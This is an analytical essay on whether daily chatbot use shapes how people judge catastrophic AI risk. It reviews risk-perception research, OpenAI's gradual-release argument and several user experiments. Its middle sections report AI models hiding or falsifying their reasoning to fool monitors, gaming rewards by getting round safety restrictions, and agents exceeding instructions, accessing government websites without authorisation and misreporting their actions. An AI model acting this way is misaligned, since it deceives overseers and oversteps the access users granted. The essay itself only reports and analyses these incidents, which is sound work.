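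Familiarity could also make AI seem less dangerous, even to people who get little out of it. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated hazards on a range of qualities. Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, accounted for most of the differences. Hazards score high on dread if people see them as uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and potentially catastrophic. They score high on the unknown if they seem new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on both. People saw X-rays and ordinary electricity as more familiar, less dreadful and less risky.

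Daily use should make AI seem less unknown. It might also reduce dread, because people choose to use a chatbot and can close the window whenever they like. A user who applied these impressions to AI in general might find it hard to take seriously the possibility of a system nobody could switch off.

However, the surveys also give reasons to doubt that familiarity would have much effect. People's judgments of risk followed dread and the likelihood of death much more closely than familiarity, so a technology could become familiar and still frighten people. Although X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, people who were at ease with X-rays still feared nuclear power. AI may be different because people use the same word for chatbots and for the systems that experts fear, and Lau and Nugroho found that some people call all of it "ChatGPT".

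Familiarity may matter more when somebody tries to warn people. People who know a product well are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey warnings about it, which Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) observe in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* that warnings often reach people only after they have taken the risk without coming to harm. Most people who hear a serious explanation of catastrophic AI risk in the next few years will already have used AI without coming to harm.

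The comparison is imperfect because a label on bleach is about the bleach, whereas an explanation of catastrophic risk is mostly about systems the listener has never used. Conzola also notes that how familiar people feel with a product is only loosely related to how much they have used it. If that feeling makes them ignore warnings, an occasional user who thinks they know all about AI could be more likely to ignore them than a heavy user who doesn't.

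### Judging AI by a weak product

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published a viral essay, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He argues that people are wrong to judge current AI by the ChatGPT of 2023 or early 2024, though he agrees that they had good reason to be unimpressed then, because those versions made things up. He writes that most people use free versions, which were by then more than a year behind the paid ones, and that judging AI by these is like judging smartphones by using a flip phone. For contrast, he describes giving an AI system instructions for an app, leaving the computer for four hours and returning to find the work finished and tested.

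Shumer was writing about jobs, not catastrophe, and has a business interest in people taking AI seriously. The evidence is also anecdotal, drawn from Shumer's own work, a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons not to use AI, and a law-firm partner who uses it for hours a day. But the argument carries over, because both main pathways to catastrophe depend on what AI can do. Someone whose chatbot gets simple questions wrong will find it hard to believe that a related system could guide a novice through laboratory work. This would damage understanding more directly than warm feelings about AI would, because the person would be wrong about a fact the experts' argument depends on.

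Even people who know that AI has improved may not realise which version they are using. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would assume. When asked how recent its knowledge was, voice mode gave a date two years earlier. People naturally expect the AI they can talk to will be the cleverest one.

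Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team. Karpathy wrote that the voice mode stumbled over very simple questions, while the best coding system the company sells could spend an hour reorganising an entire code base, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. One reason for the gap is that developers can improve a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the successes, which works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but marking an essay is much harder. The other reason is that coding is worth more to business customers, so companies put more effort into it.

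If Karpathy is right, a subscription will not solve the problem. Shumer tells readers to pay for the best model and use it for demanding work, but a subscriber who only asks it for recipes still won't see it break into a server. Most people never have a reason to try the abilities that matter most for catastrophic misuse. The public also cannot use models that a company is still testing.

People can accept all this about AI's abilities and still reject the alarm. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agree that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but call the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Correcting what people believe about AI's abilities would give them one part of the argument about catastrophe, but they would still need to know why a capable system might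 escape control, or what obstacles remain for someone building a weapon with a model's help.

The argument that weak products make people complacent also conflicts with the arguments that liking AI and being familiar with it do. It implies that the happiest users of the best products should be among the most worried, because they have seen what AI can do, whereas the other two imply that those users should be the least worried. If both effects exist and cancel out, a survey that grouped all daily users together would find little difference between them and everyone else. Researchers would need to ask which product people use and what they use it for, as well as how often.

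### Small failures, bad surprises and justified calm

One objection is that chatbots frequently fail. The students in Haifa often took the gamble because their clicks had shown them few or no losses. But chatbot users regularly see invented facts, wrong sums and pointless refusals, so they can hardly conclude that AI always works as intended.

People who use AI every day do see it fail, but it matters what they conclude from the failures. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case might decide that its developers don't fully control what it does, which is close to what many experts say, or that anything so foolish could never be dangerous. The second conclusion is easy to reach but weak, because a system can be bad at one task and very good at another. The case that daily use misleads people depends on the second conclusion being more common than the first, and the only way to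 find out is to ask users what they infer.

Another objection is that experience can make people more afraid. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also mattered more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. With so few students the exact figures don't mean much, but they suggest people are calm until something goes wrong and can then change their minds abruptly. Someone whose AI agent has just deleted a year's work may be more receptive to a warning than someone who has never used one.

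Slovic's work suggests that this reaction may weaken as AI becomes more familiar. A small accident in a new and poorly understood technology can alarm the public more than a train crash that kills many people, because people take the accident as a sign that worse is to come. They don't see a train crash that way because trains are familiar. If people come to see AI as they see trains, they may treat its accidents as ordinary faults, including any that are early signs of something worse. And nobody would have the chance to learn from extinction or a permanent loss of control after it happened.

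The hardest objection to answer is that users who worry less may be right. People who know a rare event only from a description tend to give it too much weight, as the students who read the odds did. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) treats description and experience as two powerful but imperfect ways of learning about risks, including large ones such as pandemics and cyberwarfare. Someone who has only read frightening articles about AI might well overestimate the danger, and a year of ordinary use could bring their estimate closer to the truth.

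There is no agreed figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe to check users' estimates against, so defenders of the view that daily use misleads people have to show that users reason badly, whatever estimate they reach. For example, a user might think a catastrophe is unlikely because their chatbot has always been polite, but it would be just as polite if the danger were real. Another user might reach the same estimate because they doubt that training would produce a system that resists correction, which is a relevant reason that experts can debate.

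## The case that daily use helps people understand catastrophic risk

People need some idea of what training does before they can doubt that it would produce a system that resists correction. The case for daily use is that people get such ideas from chatbots through small, mostly harmless experiences. Users watch AI improve, catch it making things up, notice it flattering them and sometimes find that it has done something nobody asked for. An expert explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe can then start from something the listener has seen.

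The modest version of this position is only that people who use AI will follow an explanation of catastrophic risk more easily than people who have never used it. This can be true even if users don't become more worried or work out the danger by themselves.

### The argument for gradual release

The best-known version of the argument comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious commercial interest in it. In February 2023, about three months after launching ChatGPT, the company published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI said this would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening and "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" while the stakes were relatively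 low. It also said it would change the plan significantly if the harms of releasing models, such as helping malicious people, came to outweigh the benefits.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from around March 2025, says the company once imagined AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. By then, it instead expected a series of increasingly useful systems, so that people could learn to handle the next one by using the current one. In *Ten years* (December 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had released early versions "so that people can form intuitions". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, added that gradual release was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company might sometimes have to give users less power in order to make society more resilient. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* goes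 further and supports giving the world a way to slow the development of the most advanced AI when needed.

OpenAI gives no evidence in these posts that users have come to understand catastrophic risk better. Forming an intuition about what ChatGPT is good at also requires much less understanding than explaining how a system could escape control.

The argument depends on danger growing gradually, so that people encounter small failures before large ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, rejects this way of learning. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to prevent that. Even if capability grows steadily, small warnings may not come first. A system that can recognise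 a test might behave well in version after version, until one is capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

Users can't form intuitions about a model that is never released, so the public also has to be using something close to the most capable models. This became less true in 2026. OpenAI had foreseen in 2025 that it might limit some models to trusted users, or release only tools that an AI had developed. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to one approved customer at a time because of security concerns. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether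 to stop releasing the most advanced models altogether.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel expects this rule, among other benefits, to wake up the public and governments. Patel answers the objection that the best models are too dangerous to release by arguing that such models are even less fit to build their successors. That may be a good argument about safety, but 90 days of access would teach the public about a model's abilities only if people gave it tasks that revealed them.

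### Seeing AI improve

People are more likely to learn from daily use when an AI fails or changes than when it works smoothly, because a single failure shows that failures of that kind are possible, while a thousand safe conversations can't rule out a rare one.

The most obvious change that daily users see is that AI gets better. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) includes a post by a Reddit user who recalled that AI video had looked broken just a few years earlier, and that AI could now produce complete film scenes within days. Someone who has seen this improvement can reasonably infer that AI may soon do things it can't do today, so the weakness of a current system is poor evidence that later ones will be harmless. People who have never compared an old version with a new one have to take this on trust.

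People who use AI only to write cover letters may not notice it improving. Even those who notice can't tell from better AI-generated videos how far progress will go or what goals a more capable system would have.

Users can also overestimate AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people may assume that AI that does well on standard tests will do equally well on a much wider range of untested tasks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Using Astra to plan meals does not equip someone to make that judgment.

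### Confident errors and flattery

A chatbot can state an invented fact in the same assured tone as a true one. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which reports interviews with users of its chatbot Claude, quotes a Brazilian employee who had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong, and who compared the AI to a person who wouldn't admit a mistake. Experiences like this can teach users not to believe an AI just because it sounds sure, even when it is describing its own work.

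Developers have monitored models partly by having them write out their reasoning before they act. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. A user who has been misled by a confident answer should find it easier to see why developers can't find out what a model is doing just by asking it.

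However, an invented fact is usually a mistake and doesn't show that the model is trying to mislead anyone. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes but would also be better at deception, so deception may become a bigger problem as mistakes become rarer. Users who think the danger is unreliability could be reassured by a new version that rarely gets anything wrong, although its accuracy wouldn't be evidence that it was honest.

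Chatbot flattery, which training can encourage, is closer to what experts say about AI acquiring the wrong goals. Zhu and colleagues note that developers explicitly design many chatbots to keep users engaged, and cite research in which chatbots affirmed users' beliefs, including delusions. A user can infer from flattery that training may teach a system to do whatever earns a reward, even when its developers wanted something else. Mills describes a more serious version, in which models trained by trial and error get around safety restrictions if cheating earns a higher score.

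Users can make this inference only if they notice the flattery, which is difficult while they are enjoying it, and know that people's approval shaped the answer. Otherwise it just looks like politeness. Flattery also doesn't show that a system would resist correction, since developers can still retrain a chatbot that flatters people.

### Unintended behaviour and agents

Zhu and colleagues describe a user who had depended on AI for about a year when a chatbot said something "so gross and triggering" that the user felt intense guilt and shame. The company presumably didn't want it to say that. Developers don't write a chatbot's replies in advance, and an incident like this makes it easy to see that they can't foresee them all. Altman expects AI's emergent behaviours, which nobody designed, to become harder to predict as the technology advances. It is therefore reasonable to expect more capable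 systems to surprise us, but much harder to say how. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Two OpenAI models from September 2026 show how unreliable such predictions can be, because an improvement in the first did not continue in the second. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at doing only what it had permission to do. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the new model was more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done.

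AI agents let users see this kind of problem most directly, because they act on files and accounts. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop and it deletes their family photos. The owner learns that a system can do harm without ill will, just by finishing its task in a way nobody wanted, and that the damage depends on how much access it has been given. An agent that searches for a password to complete a booking shows something closer to instrumental convergence, since access to more accounts would help with almost any task. Beaumont reports a more serious example, in which OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

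Users can infer from incidents like these that more capable agents with wider access could do more harm in the same way, and that telling an agent what not to do is an unreliable safeguard. But an agent that oversteps to finish its user's task has not shown that it would gather resources for its own aims or resist being stopped. The laptop's owner can still close the program, and incidents on one laptop don't show how likely a future system is to become impossible to shut down.

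Nearly all of these lessons are about loss of control. People learn much less about biological weapons from everyday use, because the later steps in making them happen in laboratories.

### Users who think alignment has already failed

Some people connect what their chatbot does with the dangers of more powerful AI. Zhu and colleagues collected 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 on two Reddit forums. r/AIDangers mostly discusses AI's risks to society, and r/ChatbotAddiction is for people who feel they can't stop using chatbots. The researchers used language models to help identify 14 themes and give each post one main theme. Their table of results covers only 1,185 posts, less than half of those collected.

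Of these, 146 posts (12.3%) were mainly about existential risk, AI agents or alignment (getting AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want). This was the third most common theme, after addiction and recovery. In one post, a user thought a conversation with a chatbot revealed its tendency to exploit people. If its instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses", the user reasoned, a more powerful system might use people instead of helping them. Zhu and colleagues say the post treats alignment failure as already visible in today's models.

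This reasoning is partly sound, since flaws from training can carry over to later systems, but the user inferred a great deal from one conversation. A chatbot might list someone's weaknesses because they asked for honest feedback. The researchers published only a summary of the post, so readers can't check whether that happened here.

The study can't show how common such posts were. The figure of 146 includes people who got their ideas elsewhere, such as a young user who panicked after hearing experts talk about extinction, and another who worried that a system rewarded by human feedback might manipulate the humans who gave it. But the researchers gave each post only one main theme, so they may have classified some posts about visible failures under another heading. The appendix contains just one clear example of a user who thought alignment had already failed, which shows that people can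 make the connection but not that many do.

### Too stupid to be dangerous?

A user who keeps seeing AI make silly mistakes may decide that it could never be dangerous. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives this objection some support. Participants in its experiment expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Someone who thinks this way and sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word will probably underestimate its knowledge of biology.

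*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a more measured reaction. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

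The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a gap that could well be due to chance. People seemed to care how often the tool failed but not much about whether it failed on easy diagrams, although easy errors had a slightly larger effect on how useful they said they expected AI to be. But the bids measured reliance, and someone who wouldn't trust AI with a diagram might still think it was dangerous.

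Neither experiment tested the objection directly, but regular users have the evidence they need to reject the idea that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. They have seen it fail at one task and do brilliantly at another, and some have seen an embarrassing error disappear in the next version. An agent can also do damage because it is stupid, for example by misunderstanding an instruction and deleting files. It is doubtful that users connect these observations without help. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* argues that even repeated use doesn't fully correct people's misjudgments of what AI can do.

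### How typical these users are

People who post on a forum called AIDangers are not typical, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent extreme experiences. Anthropic interviewed a much broader group. During one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries told an AI interviewer what they hoped for and feared from AI. Claude then sorted their answers and could record several concerns for one person.

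Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. Human autonomy was a concern for 21.9%, but this category included people becoming passive and having AI forced on them, as well as AI making decisions without oversight. Only 6.7%, or about 5,400 people, mentioned existential risk, according to aiscroll's summary of the results, *What 81,000 People Want from AI*.

The 6.7% doesn't measure what people learn from using AI. Some of the people it counts probably got the idea from the news, and some it leaves out may have understood the risk but not mentioned it because they thought it was remote. Everyone interviewed was a Claude user who had volunteered. Still, the results make it hard to believe that everyday use leads most people to think about catastrophe.

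Most users who run into AI's faults probably draw a practical lesson. One student in the Reddit study handed in AI-generated work without checking it, failed the course because the work contained made-up material, and blamed the failure on relying too much on AI. This conclusion is sensible, but it is very different from asking how developers would control a more capable system.

The claim that use alone teaches people about catastrophic risk therefore looks weak. The more modest claim, that use helps people understand an expert's explanation of the risk, is still plausible. An expert explaining why developers can't simply trust a capable system's work could start with a student's own experience of AI work that looked fine until somebody checked it. Defenders of this claim still have to show that the student would understand the rest of the explanation better than someone who had never used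 AI.

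## Experiments on whether using a chatbot changes perceived danger

Researchers have run several experiments on whether using a chatbot changes how dangerous people say AI is. They randomly assigned who used a chatbot or when people used it, so self-selection can't explain the results. They do not seem to have tested the harder question of whether people who use AI follow an explanation of catastrophic risk better than people who don't.

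Three of the four experiments date from April to July 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot, and the fourth from spring 2025. In the largest, people who had just used ChatGPT for office work were about 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI is a serious threat to humanity. The other three found little or no change in people's broader views of AI. But two of those three could easily have missed an effect of that size, and the third measured something else, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

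### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, studied how first-hand experience of AI affects people's politics. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

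All participants improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a practice test for US law schools. The top 10% of each group earned a bonus. The whole survey took a median of 28 minutes. After the tasks, they rated statements about AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted how many agreed with each statement or, for job loss, how many thought it likely.

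| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| AI or other technology will replace me in my job | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |

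The paper's text gives a single range of 7 to 10 points for the first two rows, but its detailed results list them separately. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 16 points for the threat to humanity and about 2 to 14 for government limits. The drop in fear of losing one's job could well be due to chance, but the drop in perceived threat almost certainly isn't. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap that large would appear in about 1 in 1,000 experiments. The researchers asked six questions of this kind, which made a chance finding more likely, but the probability is still below 1% after adjusting for that.

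Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI, so they are unlikely to have gone looking for the opposite result. The result was similar for men and women. Excluding participants who already used ChatGPT often left the overall pattern intact, although some results became less certain.

A bigger worry is that the researchers told the control group not to use ChatGPT. That instruction could itself have made AI seem more threatening, for example by bringing cheating to mind. In a pre-test, the researchers tried a control group without mentioning AI to its members, but they dropped it because the answers were generally worse and many people used ChatGPT anyway. Without such a group, nobody can say how much of the 10-point gap came from using ChatGPT and how much from the ban. Participants who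 were encouraged to use ChatGPT might also have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear good things about it.

The participants weren't typical of the public in 2023 either. Only 16% of the people YouGov approached that spring had their own ChatGPT account. Two-thirds of the final sample were men, and about four-fifths had a degree.

At the end of the survey, participants wrote a few sentences about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The researchers identified themes in the answers using a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together. The ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the limitations of current AI (1.4 percentage points) and slightly less about the need to help people who lose their jobs. The share about ethics and safety didn't change. These shifts are tiny, but they suggest that the group may have found AI less threatening because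 some people saw its weaknesses firsthand. Yet the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, so they could equally have felt less threatened because they liked it.

The article has since appeared in the Journal of European Public Policy. The abstract of that version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), concentrates on job risk and support for retraining and no longer mentions attitudes to AI. At least part of the finding apparently remains in the published study, since a summary from Haslberger's employer, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025), still reports that the ChatGPT group felt more positive about AI and was less likely to want the government to restrict it. The summary doesn't mention the threat to humanity, so the figure of 10.2 points rests on the 2024 version.

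### Ten minutes of conversation

In the other two experiments from 2023, people chatted with a bot. In April, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, assigned some of their 220 participants to chat briefly with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and the rest to no conversation. Those who chatted were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do.

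The researchers also asked about AI in other areas, including medicine, recruitment and government. Fear fell in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and people's hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same. If this pattern is real, a pleasant conversation makes people more comfortable with the chatbot, and perhaps with similar tools, but doesn't change their views on remote dangers. However, with 220 people, chance could easily produce a drop in one area and no clear drop in another even if the two areas don't differ.

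Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked about catastrophe more directly in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. P(doom) is a half-joking name for the probability that AI will cause disaster. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiment. In June 2023, the researchers recruited 402 US residents online and randomly assigned some to use ChatGPT or an AI companion app (Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes. The rest went straight to the survey, which included statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most participants disagreed with these statements.

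The article's abstract confirms that the researchers tested the effect of the chat but doesn't give the result. According to OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, the chat didn't significantly change people's attitudes to AI. The only difference it reports is that people who had just talked to a chatbot were less interested in talking to another one. This finding deserves less confidence than the others because its source is a vendor's summary that gives no figures for the difference between the groups.

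If the summary is accurate, people who lost interest in chatbots after a conversation probably didn't come away with the kind of warm feeling that could make AI as a whole seem safer.

### Five days of talking to ChatGPT as a friend

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) reports on a longer experiment, with 52 people recruited from a university in Singapore between March and June 2025. For five evenings in a row, they talked about anything they liked with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. A standard prompt on the first evening instructed it to behave like a friend. In another week, the same people kept a diary for five evenings instead. The order of the two weeks was random, and participants answered a survey at the end of each.

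After the chatbot week, people rated AI as much better at understanding their feelings (68 out of 100, compared with 52 after the diary week) and as slightly more alive. But their general attitude to AI was almost identical, at 3.37 on a five-point scale after chatting and 3.40 after writing a diary (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.15 to +0.10). Their sense of safety didn't change either, though the researchers measured this by asking people to choose between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed", which has little to do with catastrophe. Answers to the three items also agreed poorly with one another.

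The interval is surprisingly narrow for only 52 people because the researchers compared each person with themselves, which removed most of the differences between individuals. But this design would understate a lasting change in attitude. The 27 people who chatted first took both surveys after the chatting. If five days with ChatGPT had changed their attitude for good, they would have given the same answers in both weeks, which would have counted as no effect. A lasting change could show up only in the 25 people who kept the diary first, so it would look about half its real size in the average. The researchers could have solved this by asking about attitudes before the experiment began, but they didn't.

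So the result counts against a change in attitude that appears during a week of chatting and fades soon afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about a gradual, permanent change, which is the kind the argument about daily use concerns.

### What a small experiment can miss

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there is none or because too few people took part. By convention, researchers want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

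2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

If Guingrich and Graziano split their 402 participants evenly, each group had 201 people. The formula then gives 2.8 × √(2/201), or 0.28 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question where opinion divides about evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.28 is a shift of 14 points. The study had a fair chance of missing a smaller shift.

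Suppose the true effect is a drop from 50% to 43%, or 7 points. The number of people needed in each group is

2.8² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 790.

None of the experiments came close to that. The table shows the same calculation for the three from 2023, assuming groups of equal size in the two smaller ones. The last column gives each experiment's chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the 10-point drop in perceived threat.

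| Experiment | People per group | Smallest shift it could reliably detect | Chance of detecting a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | 504 and 537 | 9 points | About 90% |
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | About 201 | 14 points | About 50% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | About 110 | 19 points | About 33% |
| Needed for a 7-point shift | About 790 | 7 points | About 98% |

These figures are rough. A scale that averages several questions is more precise than a single question, and adjusting for what people thought beforehand adds further precision. But the figures show why it would be a mistake to simply tally the experiments as one for an effect and two against. If a short session with a chatbot really did lower agreement by 10 points everywhere, both smaller experiments would still have about a one-in-three chance of missing it. Even if the two groups in the 402-person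 experiment had given exactly the same average answer, the confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 10 points either way.

The null results make very large effects unlikely. If ten minutes with a chatbot cut the share of people who fear an AI takeover by 20 or 30 percentage points, an experiment with 402 people would almost certainly have detected the drop.

Sample size also casts some doubt on the positive result. An experiment that can reliably detect only shifts of 9 points or more will often miss a true shift of 5 points. When it does detect one, chance has usually made the shift look bigger than it is. The real drop in perceived threat may therefore be smaller than 10 points, and a repeat would need well over 1,041 people to measure it properly.

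### Useful work or small talk

Sample size could explain the whole disagreement, but the experiments also gave people different things to do. In the one that found a clear drop in perceived threat, participants had a task to complete and a bonus to win, and ChatGPT helped with both. In the other three, they chatted with a chatbot. Someone who has just watched a chatbot turn an angry email into a polite one has seen a benefit of AI. If people judge risks partly by how they feel about a technology, seeing that benefit should make AI seem less dangerous. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation, since belief in the benefits rose by about as much as perceived threat fell.

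The GPT-3.5 experiment fits it less well. Its participants enjoyed the chatbot more and feared it less after talking to it, but that good feeling didn't noticeably spread to speculative dangers. Perhaps people need to find AI useful, not just enjoy it. Or perhaps the feeling did spread a little and the experiment was too small to show it. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a survey of people who already used either ChatGPT or Replika, found that the two groups saw AI as about equally threatening. But they had chosen their own chatbots, so this result can't show whether the kind of use matters.

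Researchers could test the explanation quite cheaply by giving all participants the same chatbot and randomly assigning some to work with it and others just to talk to it.

Prior experience with chatbots is a less promising explanation. Haslberger and colleagues expected a larger effect on complete novices than on their own participants, who all had accounts and so already had some idea of what ChatGPT could do. But many people had little or no experience of chatbots in April 2023, and views on speculative matters did not change in that month's experiment. Having an account was also weak evidence of experience, since 23% of the account holders said they never used ChatGPT and only 30% used it at least once a week.

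### What the questions asked

The wording of the questions could explain much of any change in people's answers. The statement "AI poses a serious threat to humanity" is vague enough to cover extinction, mass unemployment, fake news and children not learning to write essays. Someone who has just used ChatGPT for office work could reasonably become less worried about one or two of these and change their answer without having thought about extinction.

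The statement "I worry that AI will take over the world" is narrower, and it measures worry rather than judgment. People can think a takeover is possible without worrying about it. According to OwnYourAI, participants in that experiment averaged 3.40 out of 7 on the statements about doom, which leans toward disagreement, but 5.06 on statements about AI's negative impact on society. How concerned they appeared therefore depended on which statements they were rating, and an experience that changes one of these answers may not change the other.

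The attitude scale in the Singapore experiment relates even less directly to catastrophic risk. It includes statements such as "I want to use technologies that rely on AI", which someone could strongly agree with while believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

Researchers also lose detail when they reduce a five-point scale to the percentage of participants who agree. A fall from 49% to 39% might mean that a tenth of participants came to reject the idea that AI threatens humanity, or that they moved from "agree" to the middle of the scale because they were no longer sure. The second would be a much smaller change of mind, and arguably a sensible one for people who have realised how little they know.

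All three experiments from 2023 measured people's views at the end of the same session. Someone who agrees less that AI is dangerous minutes after it has helped them may return to their old opinion within days, or the effect may grow with each useful answer. None of the researchers reported following up with participants weeks later, so the experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Stronger models and agents

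None of these experiments required participants to spend more than about half an hour with a chatbot. Someone who uses one for ten minutes a day exceeds that within a week. Multiplying the effect of half an hour by the number of half-hours of use in a year would be absurd, but there is no better way to estimate the effect of daily use from these results.

The models are also old. Of the account holders YouGov found in spring 2023, 84% had a free account, so most participants in the largest experiment probably used a system much weaker than today's. A stronger model might make AI seem safer because it would be more useful, but it would also give people fewer reasons to think of AI as limited. If people found AI less threatening in 2023 partly because they had seen how often it failed, the same experiment with a current model could produce a smaller drop in perceived threat, or even a rise.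 The University of St.Gallen notes that the results reflect the state of AI in mid-2023 and says the researchers plan follow-up work, but on job risk and social policy.

Agents might affect perceived danger differently from chatbots, because they take actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, points out that someone whose agent has sent an email or changed a file must judge both whether it did the job correctly and whether it should have acted at all. Judging whether it should have acted is closer to the worry about losing control than anything in the 2023 experiments, where the worst ChatGPT could do was give a bad answer. The study is about trust, control and regret over handing tasks to the agent. It also cites research showing that people form expectations of a multi-purpose AI system early and revise them cautiously. If that holds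 for danger as well, people who first met AI as a clumsy writing aid may carry that impression over to agents.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) suggests that opinions about AI in general are harder to change than opinions about what a chatbot has just said. The two-week study tested warnings that appeared inside people's chatbot conversations. Participants became more critical of individual answers and rated fewer of them as correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. In follow-up accounts from 45 participants, 13 said they had kept the view they started with. Two of the five people whose trust had gone up said they were now more careful when using chatbots without the warnings, so a single rating of trust, or of danger, can miss a change in how someone thinks.

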